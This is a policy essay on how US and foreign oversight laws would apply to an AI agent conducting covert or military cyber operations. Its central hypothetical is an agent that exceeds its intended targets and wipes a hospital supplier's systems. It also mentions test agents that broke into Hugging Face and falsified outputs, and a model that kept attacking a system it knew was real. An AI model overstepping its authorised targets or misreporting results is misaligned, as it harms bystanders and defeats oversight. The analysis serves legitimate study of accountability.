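Nothing in the covert action statute or the military reporting laws exempts an operation because software carried it out. But Congress wrote them with human operators in mind, and it is less clear how much an overseer would learn about an agent under them. The easiest way to check is to apply both sets of rules, clause by clause, to one hypothetical operation.

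A militia fires rockets at American bases and coordinates the attacks through a server in a neighbouring country. At midnight an operator starts an AI agent with orders to disable the server, keep any replacement offline for 90 days, and avoid physical damage and loss of life. The agent discovers that a small IT firm maintains the server remotely. It breaks into the firm and, three hours after starting, uses the firm's maintenance tool to wipe every machine the tool manages. Some of those machines belong to a third-country company that supplies hospitals with dialysis fluid and that no American official has heard of. The company can no longer see its orders or stock.

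If the agent makes 20 decisions a minute, it will make 3,600 in its first three hours, 57,600 in 48 hours (the usual deadline for telling Congress about a sensitive military operation), and about 2.6 million in a 90-day quarter. The rate is illustrative, and most of the decisions would be trivial, such as which file to open next. But Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events after OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems, so tens of thousands of steps are plausible.

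### If the CIA runs it

The president would first have to sign a finding. Under the U.S. Code, the finding must name agencies and foreign policy objectives, but not a target, a country, a method or any limits. An objective such as "disrupt the militia's communications" would probably be enough, and an older finding about the militia in general might already cover the operation. The president would not have to mention the agent, or even know about it.

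Broad wording would also protect the CIA afterwards. A finding cannot be retroactive, so the president could not approve the damage to the hospital supplier once it was done. When an agent runs the operation, that rule gives lawyers a reason to draft the finding loosely. A finding that named only the server would not authorise the attack on the IT firm, but one that approved action against the militia's "supporting infrastructure" would arguably cover the firm and perhaps everything it managed.

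Even under a narrow finding, the CIA could argue that the damage in the supplier's country needed no approval of its own. Covert action means activity to influence conditions abroad, and nobody was trying to influence anything in that country, so the damage was a side effect of an approved action. This argument is reasonable and would apply equally to a human team's mistake, but it means that a finding sets no limit on accidental harm.

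The company that supplied the AI model would probably not appear in the finding. The president must disclose in the finding any plan to use a third party, but this requirement excludes government contractors, and a company that sells its model to the CIA is one. If the CIA instead downloaded a model that anyone may use, its maker would not be a contractor. But the requirement covers only third parties that participate "in any significant way", and publishing a model months earlier probably would not count. The requirement might cover a company that ran the agent on its own computers for a customer it believed to be private. Even then, the finding would only have to state that the CIA expected to use a third party, without naming it.

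The clause on changes becomes important at hour three. The president must normally report a "significant change" or a "significant undertaking" before it starts. The damage to the supplier looks significant by at least two of the factors the president must consider, the risk to life and the risk to diplomatic relations. But those factors apply only to undertakings, and an undertaking is something people set out to do. "Change" is a looser term, with no factors listed in the statute. A committee could argue that the operation changed when it spread to a hospital supplier in another country, whatever anyone intended. The CIA could answer that the plan is the same and only the results differ. The CIA's reading fits the clause better because the clause calls for a report in advance, which is impossible for an accident.

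The agency's position would weaken once an officer read the log. If the officer learned at hour four what had happened and let the agent continue unchanged, a person would have chosen to run an operation with a known danger to hospitals. The change clause covers that choice much more naturally. An agency that checked its agents hourly could therefore have to report sooner than one that checked them weekly, which would give agencies a reason to check less often.

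The CIA must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including "significant failures". This clause fits the hospital supplier case best because it does not depend on what anyone intended or expected. But it sets no deadline, and the CIA can report a failure only after recognising it. If the agent recorded the wipe as "212 machines cleared", its operators might think the operation had succeeded.

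Either committee could then request the log, but the statute covers only material in the CIA's "possession, custody, or control". It does not require the CIA to keep a log, and the CIA might argue that a log stored on the model company's servers was outside its control. Even if the committee got the log, an aide who spent ten seconds on each decision would need 160 hours, or four working weeks, to read the first 48 hours of the operation, and about three and a half years to read the full 90 days.

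### If Cyber Command runs it

The secretary of defense could authorise the military version without a finding, because section 394 of the U.S. Code treats secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities. The most likely objection is that the 1991 negotiators expected a military commander to have "direction and control" of such activities. A commander directs the agent by setting its goal, but it is doubtful how much anyone controls an agent that chooses how to reach that goal.

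The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security, defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. An agent that reported to its operators every few minutes might meet that definition, but the agents in the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plan probably would not, because they would work inside networks with no outside connection and report as little as possible.

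If an agent were outside its commander's control, the operation might lose its military status and become a covert action that no president had approved. Government lawyers are unlikely to accept this argument, and the history supports them. The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that President George H. W. Bush, after rejecting an earlier version of the bill, promised to work with Congress to keep the meaning of covert action unchanged, particularly for "the historic missions of the armed forces". The dispute was about which organisation gave the orders, and in this case a military officer gave them. Section 394 also does not repeat the words "direction and control".

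On this view, the agent is a weapon that an officer used, like a missile, and the operation stays military however far the agent strays. This reading is more convincing, but it makes the control condition nearly useless for overseeing agents, because a commander could meet it without knowing which country the agent had reached.

#### The 48-hour notices

Section 395 of the U.S. Code requires a 48-hour notice only if an operation meets conditions on both target and risk. The target must be a foreign terrorist organisation, a country or a country's proxies, and the United States must not be openly fighting it. Causing medium or high collateral effects is one way to meet the risk condition.

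The wording on resulting effects covers harm that planners failed to predict, which seems to include the damage to the hospital supplier. But that damage triggers the notice only if the operation also meets the condition about its intended target. However serious the damage is, no notice is required if the militia is neither a terrorist organisation nor a state's proxy, or if American forces are openly fighting it.

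The timing is also a problem. The notice is due within 48 hours "following such operation", and the agent's orders run for 90 days. If the operation ends when the agent stops, the Pentagon could wait 92 days from the start before sending a notice about something that happened at hour three. If disabling each replacement server counts as a separate operation, notices might arrive every few days. The secretary writes the procedures for these notices and could define what counts as one operation, but the statute doesn't require it.

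Section 396 might work better, because its 48-hour notice duty depends on whether a military department has approved the tool as a weapon. If a department approved the agent itself as a weapon, every attack with it would require notice, regardless of the target or what anyone had expected. If the department approved only the attack tools that came with the agent, the section would not cover the damage to the supplier, which the agent caused with the IT firm's own maintenance tool. No military lawyer had reviewed that tool.

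The quarterly briefing would cover the operation in any case. The officials preparing it would have to reduce some 2.6 million decisions to a few pages, and they would decide whether to mention the supplier. The committees might not learn that an agent was involved. The U.S. Code's *Title 10, Chapter 19* has 13 sections on cyber and information operations, and none of their titles mentions AI or autonomy. Neither of the two sections that require notice within 48 hours requires the Pentagon to report that software chose the targets.

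### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive counts a lethal weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once switched on. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected are semi-autonomous. An agent sent against a named server looks semi-autonomous until it attacks the IT firm, which no person selected.

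The 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" as a use of force that damages people or objects that the operators "did not intend to be the targets", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. That describes what happened at hour three, except that wiping a company's computers may not count as force.

The directive does not cover the agent, however. The Department of Defense (2012) excluded autonomous cyber systems from the original directive, and its 2023 rewrite also excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion still applied in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the 2023 rules, as the department summarised them, an armed drone with the same freedom would have to perform reliably in realistic tests, and its design would have to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive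 does not impose these requirements on a cyber agent, although other policies, some of them classified, may impose them.

The exclusion may have changed since then. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the new version was due by early September, but it does not appear to have become public by early December. The order does not specify whether the update should cover cyber systems.

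Extending the directive to cyber agents would help Congress only indirectly, because the directive is an internal Pentagon policy. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision that would require the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any waiver under the directive within 30 days. Because the directive excludes cyber agents, they need no waiver, and Congress would receive no such notice about them. The directive does not apply to the CIA's AI agents, because the CIA is not part of the Pentagon.

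The June memorandum also weakens a possible check that no statute relied on. The company that supplied the model might notice the agent attacking a hospital supplier, as Anthropic noticed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system their personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule has a good reason, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war, but it also means the company could not stop the attack and could only complain about it.

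### An influence agent whose posts reach Americans

Congress has tried to keep the government's secret propaganda away from Americans with bans that depend on what officials intended. Those bans could be hard to apply to an AI agent that runs an influence campaign. Suppose an agent is ordered to weaken support for the militia in the militia's home country. It runs several hundred fake accounts and measures its success by how often people share its posts. It soon finds that posts in English about the militia's atrocities spread best, because emigrants in the United States pass them on and American reporters quote them. By the second week, most of its readers are American, and some are urging Congress to send aid to the government fighting the militia.

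If the CIA ran this agent, the relevant rule would be the ban on covert action intended to influence American politics, opinion, policy or media. The posts have influenced at least two of these, but neither the president nor the operator intended that. The agent's preference for American readers is unlikely to count as intent, for the same reason that a machine cannot commit a crime.

Officials can arguably intend a result without wanting it, if they know it is almost certain. An operator who saw the audience figures in week two and left the agent running would struggle to argue that nobody meant to influence Americans. Never looking at the figures would be safer for the operator, so the ban gives officials a reason to stay ignorant, which is the habit the Church Committee condemned.

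The military's ban may be slightly stricter. It covers spending on clandestine programmes "designed to influence" Americans, and a committee can examine a programme's design. The committee could ask whether the agent was instructed to avoid American readers, or whether a share by someone in Michigan counted towards the agent's success in the same way as a share by someone in the militia's home country. If American shares counted, the committee could at least argue that the design encouraged the agent to seek them.

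The duty to inform American ambassadors would have a similar gap. Section 399 of the U.S. Code applies only where the military intends "to cause an effect", so it would cover the ambassador in the militia's home country but not those in neighbouring countries that share its language, even if the posts spread there within hours.

### Deeks's warning

Some of these difficulties were foreseeable before agents could do much. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Deeks (2020) argued that autonomous cyber tools would shift power from legislatures to executives, and from civilian agencies to the armed forces. Her main worry was that tools that counterattack at machine speed would draw countries into a conflict nobody chose. The hospital supplier case is a smaller problem, but most of the analysis applies to it.

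Deeks wrote that legislators may not know a system exists, because spending laws do not always describe weapons in detail. If they do know, they may not understand it. People inside an agency can also misunderstand their own systems. In 2013 the director of national intelligence said the National Security Agency had broken court rules on its bulk collection of phone records because parts of the agency did not share an understanding of how the system worked and had unintentionally misdescribed it to the court. The CIA could likewise misinform the committees in good faith, telling them that an agent attacks only the militia's server because its officers believe that is the operation they started.

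Deeks's point about lost time is only partly right for this operation. Deeks expected legislators to have no chance to discuss particular operations once a state had released a tool that could do substantial harm outside its own networks. But the intelligence committees would normally see the CIA's finding beforehand and could object to the whole plan. The defense committees hear about military cyber operations afterwards even when people carry them out, so using an agent doesn't deprive them of prior notice. Lawyers and diplomats inside the government lose more of their chance to step in, because a human team that found the IT firm might have paused to ask permission, and somebody might have asked who the firm's other customers were.

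Review afterwards would also be difficult because, as Deeks pointed out, there is no war zone where reporters can talk to soldiers about what they saw. That is less of a problem when an operation harms a bystander such as the hospital supplier, which would notice that its machines were blank. It would probably hire a security company, which might publish its findings. But the supplier would most likely blame criminals, and a member of Congress who read about the case would have no reason to connect it with a militia in another country.

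Deeks expected the armed forces to gain power within the executive branch because they build and operate the tools, while foreign and justice ministries often lack the expertise to question them. Deeks also expected engineers to gain influence over lawyers within each agency. American law adds to the military's advantage, because an official who wanted to use the agent quickly could choose the military route and avoid both a finding and prior notice to Congress.

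#### The War Powers Resolution

The War Powers Resolution, which a legislator would probably turn to if they feared an operation might start a war, requires reports within 48 hours and limits hostilities to 60 days. Deeks thought that it "quite clearly would not apply" to most cyber operations, autonomous or not. The agent's operator works at a desk, and the operation deploys no American troops. Deeks added that cyber exchanges rarely endanger troops, so on the executive branch's view of the Constitution they would almost never need Congress's approval in advance.

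The Trump administration has since denied that even its deadly strikes on boats count as hostilities, and wiping a company's computers is much further from the ordinary meaning of the word. The Resolution would probably not apply even if hospital patients died because the supplier could not deliver dialysis fluid. It might apply if the supplier's country attacked American forces in return, but by then Congress would be debating a conflict that had already begun.

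Congress has approved some cyber operations in advance. A 2018 provision that Deeks discusses allows military action in foreign cyberspace to stop an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Deeks suggests that it might restrain autonomous tools, because officials must identify the attacker before relying on it. In December 2022 Congress gave the president similar authority against any foreign power conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Officials still have to identify the attacker, but it no longer has to be one of those four countries. Neither provision would cover the operation against the militia unless a foreign power was behind the militia and was attacking American networks.

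### Could officials approve the agent instead of each step?

Deeks also thought autonomy might improve oversight, because someone has to decide in advance what an agent may do. That gives diplomats and lawyers from several agencies a chance to set limits, which they seldom get when a commander makes decisions during an operation.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, proposed precautions that officials could plan for at this stage. They include mapping an adversary's network beforehand, having a second system watch the agent, helping to repair damage, and regularly reviewing how agents perform in the field. Mapping might have revealed the IT firm's other customers. A second system could have blocked any command to a machine outside an approved list, which would have prevented the hospital supplier from losing its data.

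Margulies argues that a state should help repair the damage its countermeasures do in third countries wherever it can. This is harder when the operation is deniable, because if the United States offered to restore the supplier's files, it would be admitting responsibility for wiping them.

The Pentagon already reports the results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons to Congress every quarter, which gives Congress some information from the design stage. A committee that noticed a new agent in those results could ask what limits the reviewers had assumed. The covert action statute doesn't require similar reports.

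If officials approve the agent in advance, strict limits will make it less useful. With a short list of permitted machines, it would have stayed out of the IT firm and might never have reached the militia's server. Officials who want results will ask for a longer list, and a list that includes "any system that gives access to the target" hardly limits anything. Deeks also assumed, reasonably in 2020, that people would still have to tailor many cyber tools to particular targets, which would give legislators something specific to ask about. Agents that can find their own way into a target's systems need much less of that preparation.

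The case for logs is stronger. Deeks suggested that transparent algorithms might be easier to audit than people. When the Church Committee investigated the Castro plots, it had to rely heavily on officials' memories of deliberately vague conversations. A complete log would show when the agent sent the wipe command, which machines received it, and what the agent had already learned about their owners. It might also include the agent's written reasoning. In one set of Anthropic's tests, a model wrote that the system it was attacking was real and then continued the attack. Investigators rarely get such clear evidence about a human officer.

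However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their outputs. Even a perfect log would cover only the agent, not what the president's advisers had decided to leave out of the briefing.

### Compared with overseeing drones

The government counted 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015. At 20 decisions a minute, the agent would make that many in less than 24 minutes. Most of its decisions would be far less serious than a strike, so the comparison exaggerates the problem. But the congressional aides who visited CIA headquarters each month knew which strikes they had come to see, while an aide reviewing the agent would first have to find one wipe command among thousands of harmless steps.

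Software could make that search easier. An aide could search the agent's log for every command it sent to a machine that wasn't on the approved list, which takes less expertise than judging from drone video whether an armed man belongs to al-Qaeda. In that respect the log could be better evidence than the video was, provided that somebody had written a useful list and nobody had altered the log. The intelligence committees could ask for regular reviews of this kind without a new law, as Dianne Feinstein did for drone strikes.

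The reporting deadline suits drone strikes better than cyber operations. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* requires lethal strikes to be reported within 48 hours "following such operation", the same wording section 395 uses for cyber operations. A missile strike is over in minutes, so it is clear when the notice is due.

Legislators can also question a person about an attack more easily than they can question an agent. After the first boat attack, they could ask Admiral Bradley to explain the follow-up strike. After the agent's attack on the hospital supplier, they could ask the operator about its orders and an engineer about its testing. Either might deserve blame for carelessness, but neither could explain why the agent chose to wipe every machine instead of one.

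The scores below assume that officials obey the law and that the agent keeps an accurate log. The CIA route scores higher, mainly because the intelligence committees normally hear of the plan in advance and have a clear right to request documents. The military route is easier for the government to use.

| What an overseer needs | CIA covert action | Cyber Command operation |
|---|---|---|
| A decision by an identifiable person | Mostly met. The president signs the finding but may not know that an agent will do the work. | Mostly met. The president or the secretary authorises the operation but may not know that an agent will do the work. |
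| A description to compare with what happened | Weak. The finding does not have to state a target, a method or limits. | Weak. Military plans may be more detailed, but the 48-hour notice does not have to include them. |
| Notice in time to matter | Partly met. The committees normally see the finding first, but news of the hospital supplier has no fixed deadline. | Not met. All notice to Congress comes afterwards, and the 48-hour duty may not apply. |
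| A record of events | Partly met. The committees can request the log, but the statute does not require the CIA to keep one. | Weak. The committees receive notices and summaries, and neither 48-hour section requires a log. |

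## Could overseers in other democracies do better?

The American intelligence committees normally hear about a covert action before it starts. Few other legislatures have a right to similar notice, because the laws that let their committees read secret files often bar them from examining current operations. But in Britain and the Netherlands, independent reviewers, many of them current or former judges, must approve some hacking operations in advance, a safeguard that American covert action lacks.

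### What parliamentary committees may see

| Body | Provision | May it examine a current operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Justice and Security Act 2013, section 2(3) | Only if the prime minister asks it to or officials volunteer the information |
| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Intelligence Services Act 2001, section 29(3) | No, and it may not review a finished one either |
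| France: Parliamentary Delegation for Intelligence | Ordinance of 17 November 1958, article 6 nonies | No |
| Germany: Parliamentary Control Panel | Control Panel Act | Partly: the government must inform it but can refuse in some cases |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | Act of 2017 creating the committee, section 8 | Yes, unless a minister decides that the review would be harmful |

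The British rule is less strict than politicians sometimes say. In July 2025 Ben Wallace, a former defence secretary, suggested in a radio interview that the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament could not look at current operations. The committee replied the same day that it could do so with ministers' agreement, and had done so "on numerous occasions", but conceded that it may have no right to demand the information.

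That concession matters for deniable operations because a minister who hopes to deny one has little reason to volunteer it. Under the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the prime minister also nominates the committee's members, must agree that an operation has ended before the committee can investigate it on its own initiative, and can remove material from its reports. The committee sent its report on China to the prime minister on 15 May 2023 and asked for clearance within ten working days, but did not receive it until 21 June.

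The committee also stops operating at every general election. Its members left office when Parliament dissolved at the end of May 2024, and the new members did not elect a chair until 18 December. The 90-day operation against the militia's server could have started and finished twice in that time.

Australia's committee has less access than Britain's. It may not review particular operations of the main intelligence agencies, whether past, current or planned, according to the Australian Parliament's *A. Functions of the Committee*. Those agencies include the Australian Signals Directorate, which conducts cyber operations. If one of the directorate's AI agents wiped a hospital supplier's machines, the committee could not review the operation even years later.

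In December 2025 Australia gave the committee an indirect way to raise such a case. Under the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025*, the committee can ask the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official, to inquire into whether an agency's operational activities were lawful and proper, even on matters the committee may not review itself. The Inspector-General can decline but must tell the committee. This part of the law was due to take effect in June 2026, six months after assent, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 15, 2025-26* (2025).

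The committee still has to hear of a problem before it can ask for an inquiry, and it cannot make the Inspector-General disclose certain sensitive information. The Inspector-General might therefore find out exactly what an agent did to the hospital supplier without the details reaching the legislators who requested the inquiry.

Australia also created a defence committee in March 2026. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Defence's *Role of the Committee* lists among its functions hearing about warlike operations, including ongoing conflicts, and monitoring "significant non-conflict operations". The committee can receive classified information, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Parliament passes legislation to establish Defence committee* (2026). A secret cyber operation by the armed forces might fall within these functions, but one by the Signals Directorate probably would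 not, because the defence committee may not examine anything within the intelligence committee's functions.

The French delegation consists of four senators and four deputies. The Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… la DPR et la CVFS* (2026) reproduces the law governing it, whose current text dates from July 2021. The delegation cannot see information about current operations or the instructions that public authorities have given for them, which would include the authorisation record. It also cannot see information about operational methods, even after an operation has finished, so it might never learn how an agent chose its targets.

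Four of the French legislators on the delegation also check the intelligence services' spending from special funds, and they are allowed to see any document that could justify an expense. They might therefore see an invoice for an AI agent. But they have until the end of the following year to finish their checks, so the operation would probably be long over.

According to Malik and colleagues, the German government can refuse to inform the control panel about matters at the core of the government's executive responsibility. The panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, though Malik and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist in German law might read the panel's remit differently.

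The Canadian rule is the most promising of the five. A minister who blocks a review of a current operation must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. A minister could still abuse this power, but the committee would know there was something to ask about later and which minister had blocked the review. However, the rule does not require anyone to tell the committee about an operation.

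### Can only one body in six be told?

Malik and colleagues compared oversight systems in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. They concluded that at most one, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully be notified of an autonomous cyber weapon's deployment while it was under way, and only for covert action. They discussed Canada's law but did not score it.

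They first found their results encouraging, because every body except India's defence committee had legal access to secrets and could meet in private. Then they noticed that this general access did not cover particular operations. They explain this as a political bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets because legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress. That is plausible, though they do not trace the bargain through the debates that produced each law.

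The scores are the authors' own. They read the statutes and rated each body on five questions:

- whether it has legal access to secret material;
- whether it can compel evidence;
- whether it can meet in closed session;
- whether it can publish findings;
- whether its mandate covers AI and cyber operations.

To test their scoring, they gave the same task to three separate copies of a language model that had not seen the paper. They also added a sixth question about whether the body could lawfully receive material on a current or planned operation.

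All three copies agreed on 30 of the 36 ratings, but their agreement was poor on whether a body can compel evidence. Their ratings matched the authors' exactly only 53 percent of the time, but were within one step 94 percent of the time and were generally less generous. On the sixth question, all three answered yes for the United States, partly for Germany, and no for the other four.

Copies of one model are likely to misread a statute in the same way, so their unanimity is weak evidence. They seem to have misread the British Act, which lets the committee consider information that officials volunteer about a current operation. The committee says it has looked at such operations many times, so "partly" would have been a better answer. Malik and colleagues also overlook the provision for volunteered information, and they wrongly describe section 2 of the Act as inserting a new section into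 an older law.

A narrower version of their conclusion still holds. Of the six, only the American committees appear to have a legal right to hear about a particular secret operation before it starts. British ministers can choose whether to tell their committee. That discretion may matter little for a routine operation, but it matters a lot when the government wants to hide its role from Parliament as well as from other countries.

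### Approval before the operation starts

In Britain, judicial commissioners approve and inspect the use of surveillance and hacking powers by more than 600 public authorities, including the intelligence services, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025*. They work under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who reports to the prime minister. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who wants an intelligence agency to hack a particular target signs a warrant, and a commissioner must normally approve it before it takes effect. In urgent cases, a commissioner can approve it a few days afterwards.

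The commissioner reviews the minister's reasons for thinking the hacking is necessary and proportionate. The warrant must identify the target, for example by naming a person, an organisation or a location. It must also describe the type of equipment and what the agency may do to it. A US presidential finding can leave out nearly all of this.

Such a warrant is poorly suited to an agent's open-ended search. Suppose a British agency had run the operation against the militia's server to copy its messages. A warrant for that server would not have covered the IT firm the agent broke into on the way. The agency could have asked for permission to enter "any system that gives access to the server", but a commissioner would have struggled to call that proportionate, because weighing the harm to bystanders requires some idea of who they are.

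The agency could instead have told the agent not to go beyond the approved equipment while an officer applied to extend the warrant. This would have kept the agent out of the IT firm's systems until somebody had considered the firm's other customers. It would also have delayed the operation by hours or days, and an agency that chose an agent for its speed would be tempted to ask for a wider warrant from the start.

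A larger gap is that these British warrants authorise hacking to obtain information, whereas the operation against the militia was meant to disable a server. For sabotage abroad, GCHQ or MI6 could rely on section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise otherwise unlawful acts overseas. The authorisation can cover everything done in the course of a described operation. The minister must be satisfied that the likely consequences are reasonable. That is a sensible test for an agent, but the minister belongs to the government that wants the operation. No commissioner has to approve the authorisation beforehand, and the commissioners inspect it only afterwards.

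The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence services between two bodies. The TIB, a board of three, decides whether a minister's permission for hacking or interception is lawful, and the services may not go ahead if it finds the permission unlawful. The CTIVD, a separate review committee, examines what the services then do.

A temporary Dutch law changed this division in July 2024 for investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes. Hackers working for those countries often switch computers, and the services complained that they lost track of them while waiting for new approval. In some cases the services can now add a computer to an operation without going back to the TIB for approval. In exchange, the CTIVD can supervise the operation as it happens and order the services to stop. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

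This is probably the closest existing model for supervising an agent. One body approves the purpose and the limits, the list of targets can grow, and an outsider who can halt the operation monitors the additions. But Dutch officials designed it for people, who add computers more slowly than an agent can. The agent in the militia case started at midnight and took three hours to reach the IT firm and wipe its customers' machines. To stop the agent in time, the CTIVD would have needed an automatic alert, or a rule that the agent must wait for a person's approval before entering a new organisation's network.

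### Military cyber units

Most of these reviewers oversee intelligence services, but states often assign some of the work of disabling targets to their armed forces. Britain's National Cyber Force has been run jointly since 2020 by GCHQ, an intelligence agency, and the Ministry of Defence. Malik and colleagues write that an agreement between the prime minister and the Intelligence and Security Committee brings it within the committee's remit. The committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists seven organisations under its oversight, including GCHQ and Defence Intelligence, but does not list the National Cyber Force separately.

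The committee can therefore probably ask about whatever GCHQ contributes, but how far it could investigate an operation under purely military command is less clear. The judicial commissioners face a similar limit. They can inspect authorisations that the force obtains under intelligence law, but an attack on an enemy's network during a war might rest on the government's general power to use the armed forces, which needs no warrant.

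In the Netherlands, the TIB reviews requests from the civilian and military intelligence services, but not the combat operations of the armed forces' cyber command. Germany's control panel has the gap that Malik and colleagues describe.

Australia has recently made it easier to run such operations through the military. Its 2025 oversight law also exempts defence officials from civil and criminal liability for certain computer-related conduct, according to the Australian Parliament's *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill 2025*. The government proposed a similar exemption in 2023 for conduct meant to have an effect outside the country. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 9, 2023-24* noted that this exemption seemed to come with less oversight than the equivalent protection for intelligence officers.

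The Australian Parliament's intelligence committee also noticed the problem. Its *Advisory report on the Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Bill* (2025) recommended that the government consider letting the defence force's own inspector-general investigate written notices made under the exemption, but still supported passing the bill. An Australian government deciding who should run an agent would therefore face some of the same temptation as an American one to choose the military, which may face fewer outside questions.

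### Do overseers put democracies at a disadvantage?

Some officials and commentators object that rivals such as China and Russia face none of these delays. Malik and colleagues found no Chinese institution with a mandate like that of the British or American committees. They add that no Russian legislative body reviewed NotPetya before its release, and that no public record shows who commands China's offensive cyber operations. Leaders in both countries may still have strict internal controls, but nobody independent of those leaders can check.

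This is a weak argument against parliamentary committees. Most of the committees in the table cannot demand information about a current operation, so they can hardly slow one down. The American committees can object to an operation but cannot forbid it. Notifying them takes officials very little time compared with the months it can take to prepare an attack on a well-defended target.

The objection is stronger against prior approval. The Dutch services complained specifically about losing time, and their parliament accepted the complaint. But the Dutch responded by moving part of the check to during the operation and giving an outside reviewer the power to stop it. Speed also matters most when an agent is removing an intruder from its own side's network, which a government seldom needs to deny. A day's wait for approval will rarely decide the outcome of a planned act of sabotage.

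The other half of the objection is that every additional person who knows about an operation could reveal it. That risk is real, but legislators are only one source of it. The Stuxnet leak, for example, led to the prosecution of a retired general.

Doing without overseers has disadvantages too. NotPetya spread to companies in Russia itself, including the oil company Rosneft. An independent reviewer might have asked beforehand what would stop the program from leaving Ukraine. Nobody can know whether the answer would have changed the plan, but the same question is worth asking about an agent that can copy itself.

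## Which reforms have been proposed, and what would each fix?

American reformers mostly want Congress to be told more about AI. Few would give anyone outside the executive branch the power to stop an operation, which the Dutch reviewers have. Under some proposals Congress would learn about a type of software, and under others about a particular operation. The difference matters a lot for deniable operations, because a committee that knows an agency has an attack agent still does not know whom the agent is attacking.

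### A covert action law for AI

In a 2020 article, Ashley Deeks warned that autonomous cyber tools would move power from legislatures to executives. As a remedy, Deeks's 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, proposes that Congress pass a framework statute, a single law with general rules for high-risk uses of AI in national security. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) describes its main parts. The statute would restrict how the executive branch uses such systems and require reports like those for covert action and risky cyber operations. It would also require notice of certain decisions involving AI, modeled on the War Powers Resolution, and ban AI from nuclear command and control.

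In an essay for Just Security, Deeks names the covert action statute as the model for a law on high-risk uses of AI. A law that followed the statute closely would require the president or another senior official to approve each high-risk use in writing. At present, whoever approves an operation may not know that an AI agent will carry it out. Under this law, an official would have to approve the use of the agent itself, and so would know about it. The law would also cover every agency that used the technology, so officials could not avoid it by giving the operation to Cyber Command instead of the CIA.

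But copying the covert action statute would also copy its faults, including that it allows vague approvals. If an approval said only "AI agents may be used against the militia", a committee could not tell whether it covered what happened to the hospital supplier.

Patel, a civil liberties lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, raises a more basic difficulty with rules on notice, which assume separate, identifiable actions. An AI system that supports commanders may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs require a report. This is less of a problem for sabotage, because an officer starts an agent at a particular moment with a specific goal. It is a serious problem for an agent that stays in foreign networks for years or runs hundreds of fake accounts. Deeks mentions the six-monthly reports under the War Powers Resolution as one possible model. A fixed schedule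 would suit operations with no clear end, but the 90-day operation against the militia would be over before the first report was due.

The law's effect would also depend on who decides what counts as high-risk. Successive administrations have read "hostilities" narrowly to avoid the War Powers Resolution, and future ones could read "high-risk" the same way. Congress could reduce that danger by listing the main high-risk categories in the law itself.

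The ban on AI in nuclear command systems has little to do with deniable operations, but it shows that a flat ban works when inspectors can verify compliance in advance, in this case by checking whether a system contains AI. Inspectors can't verify in advance that an agent will obey a ban on harming hospitals, because it may wipe a hospital's machines without identifying whose they are.

Deeks acknowledges that Congress may not want to do this work, since both parties see AI as a way to beat China. Her fallback is a law that only requires reports. It would be easier to pass, but it would omit the signature that identifies who decided.

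### Notice within 72 hours of approval

Malik and colleagues propose a narrower rule that any democracy could adopt. A government would have to notify a security-cleared legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of an autonomous system that can begin cyber operations without a person approving each one. The rule would apply if the government meant to use the system offensively and the system might affect civilian infrastructure.

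The notice would confirm that the government had internally identified the responsible unit and commander, and that somebody had assessed whether the likely harm was proportionate. It would also describe the scope of the targets and the foreseeable collateral effects, but would leave out the classified evidence. The committee would later publish a redacted finding.

The best feature of the proposal is when its clock starts, which can make its 72-hour deadline fall earlier than the 48-hour deadline in American law. Under American law, the committee could receive notice of the attack on the militia's server as late as day 92. Under the proposal, it would receive notice by day three, or before the launch if the unit needed more than 72 hours to prepare. The hospital supplier would still have lost its data three hours after the start, but the committee would have had nearly three months to object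 to the rest of the operation.

In the United States, Malik and colleagues propose amending section 484 so that the military reports each deployment of such a system instead of summarising its operations every quarter. They reasonably describe this as tightening an existing duty.

The first version of the proposal had a serious flaw. The duty to notify arose only once the government had determined for itself who was responsible for the deployment, so an executive that never made the determination would never owe a notice. The paper calls this the mechanism's "real vulnerability" and says the duty should be drafted to arise when somebody authorises the deployment, whether or not anyone completes the internal review.

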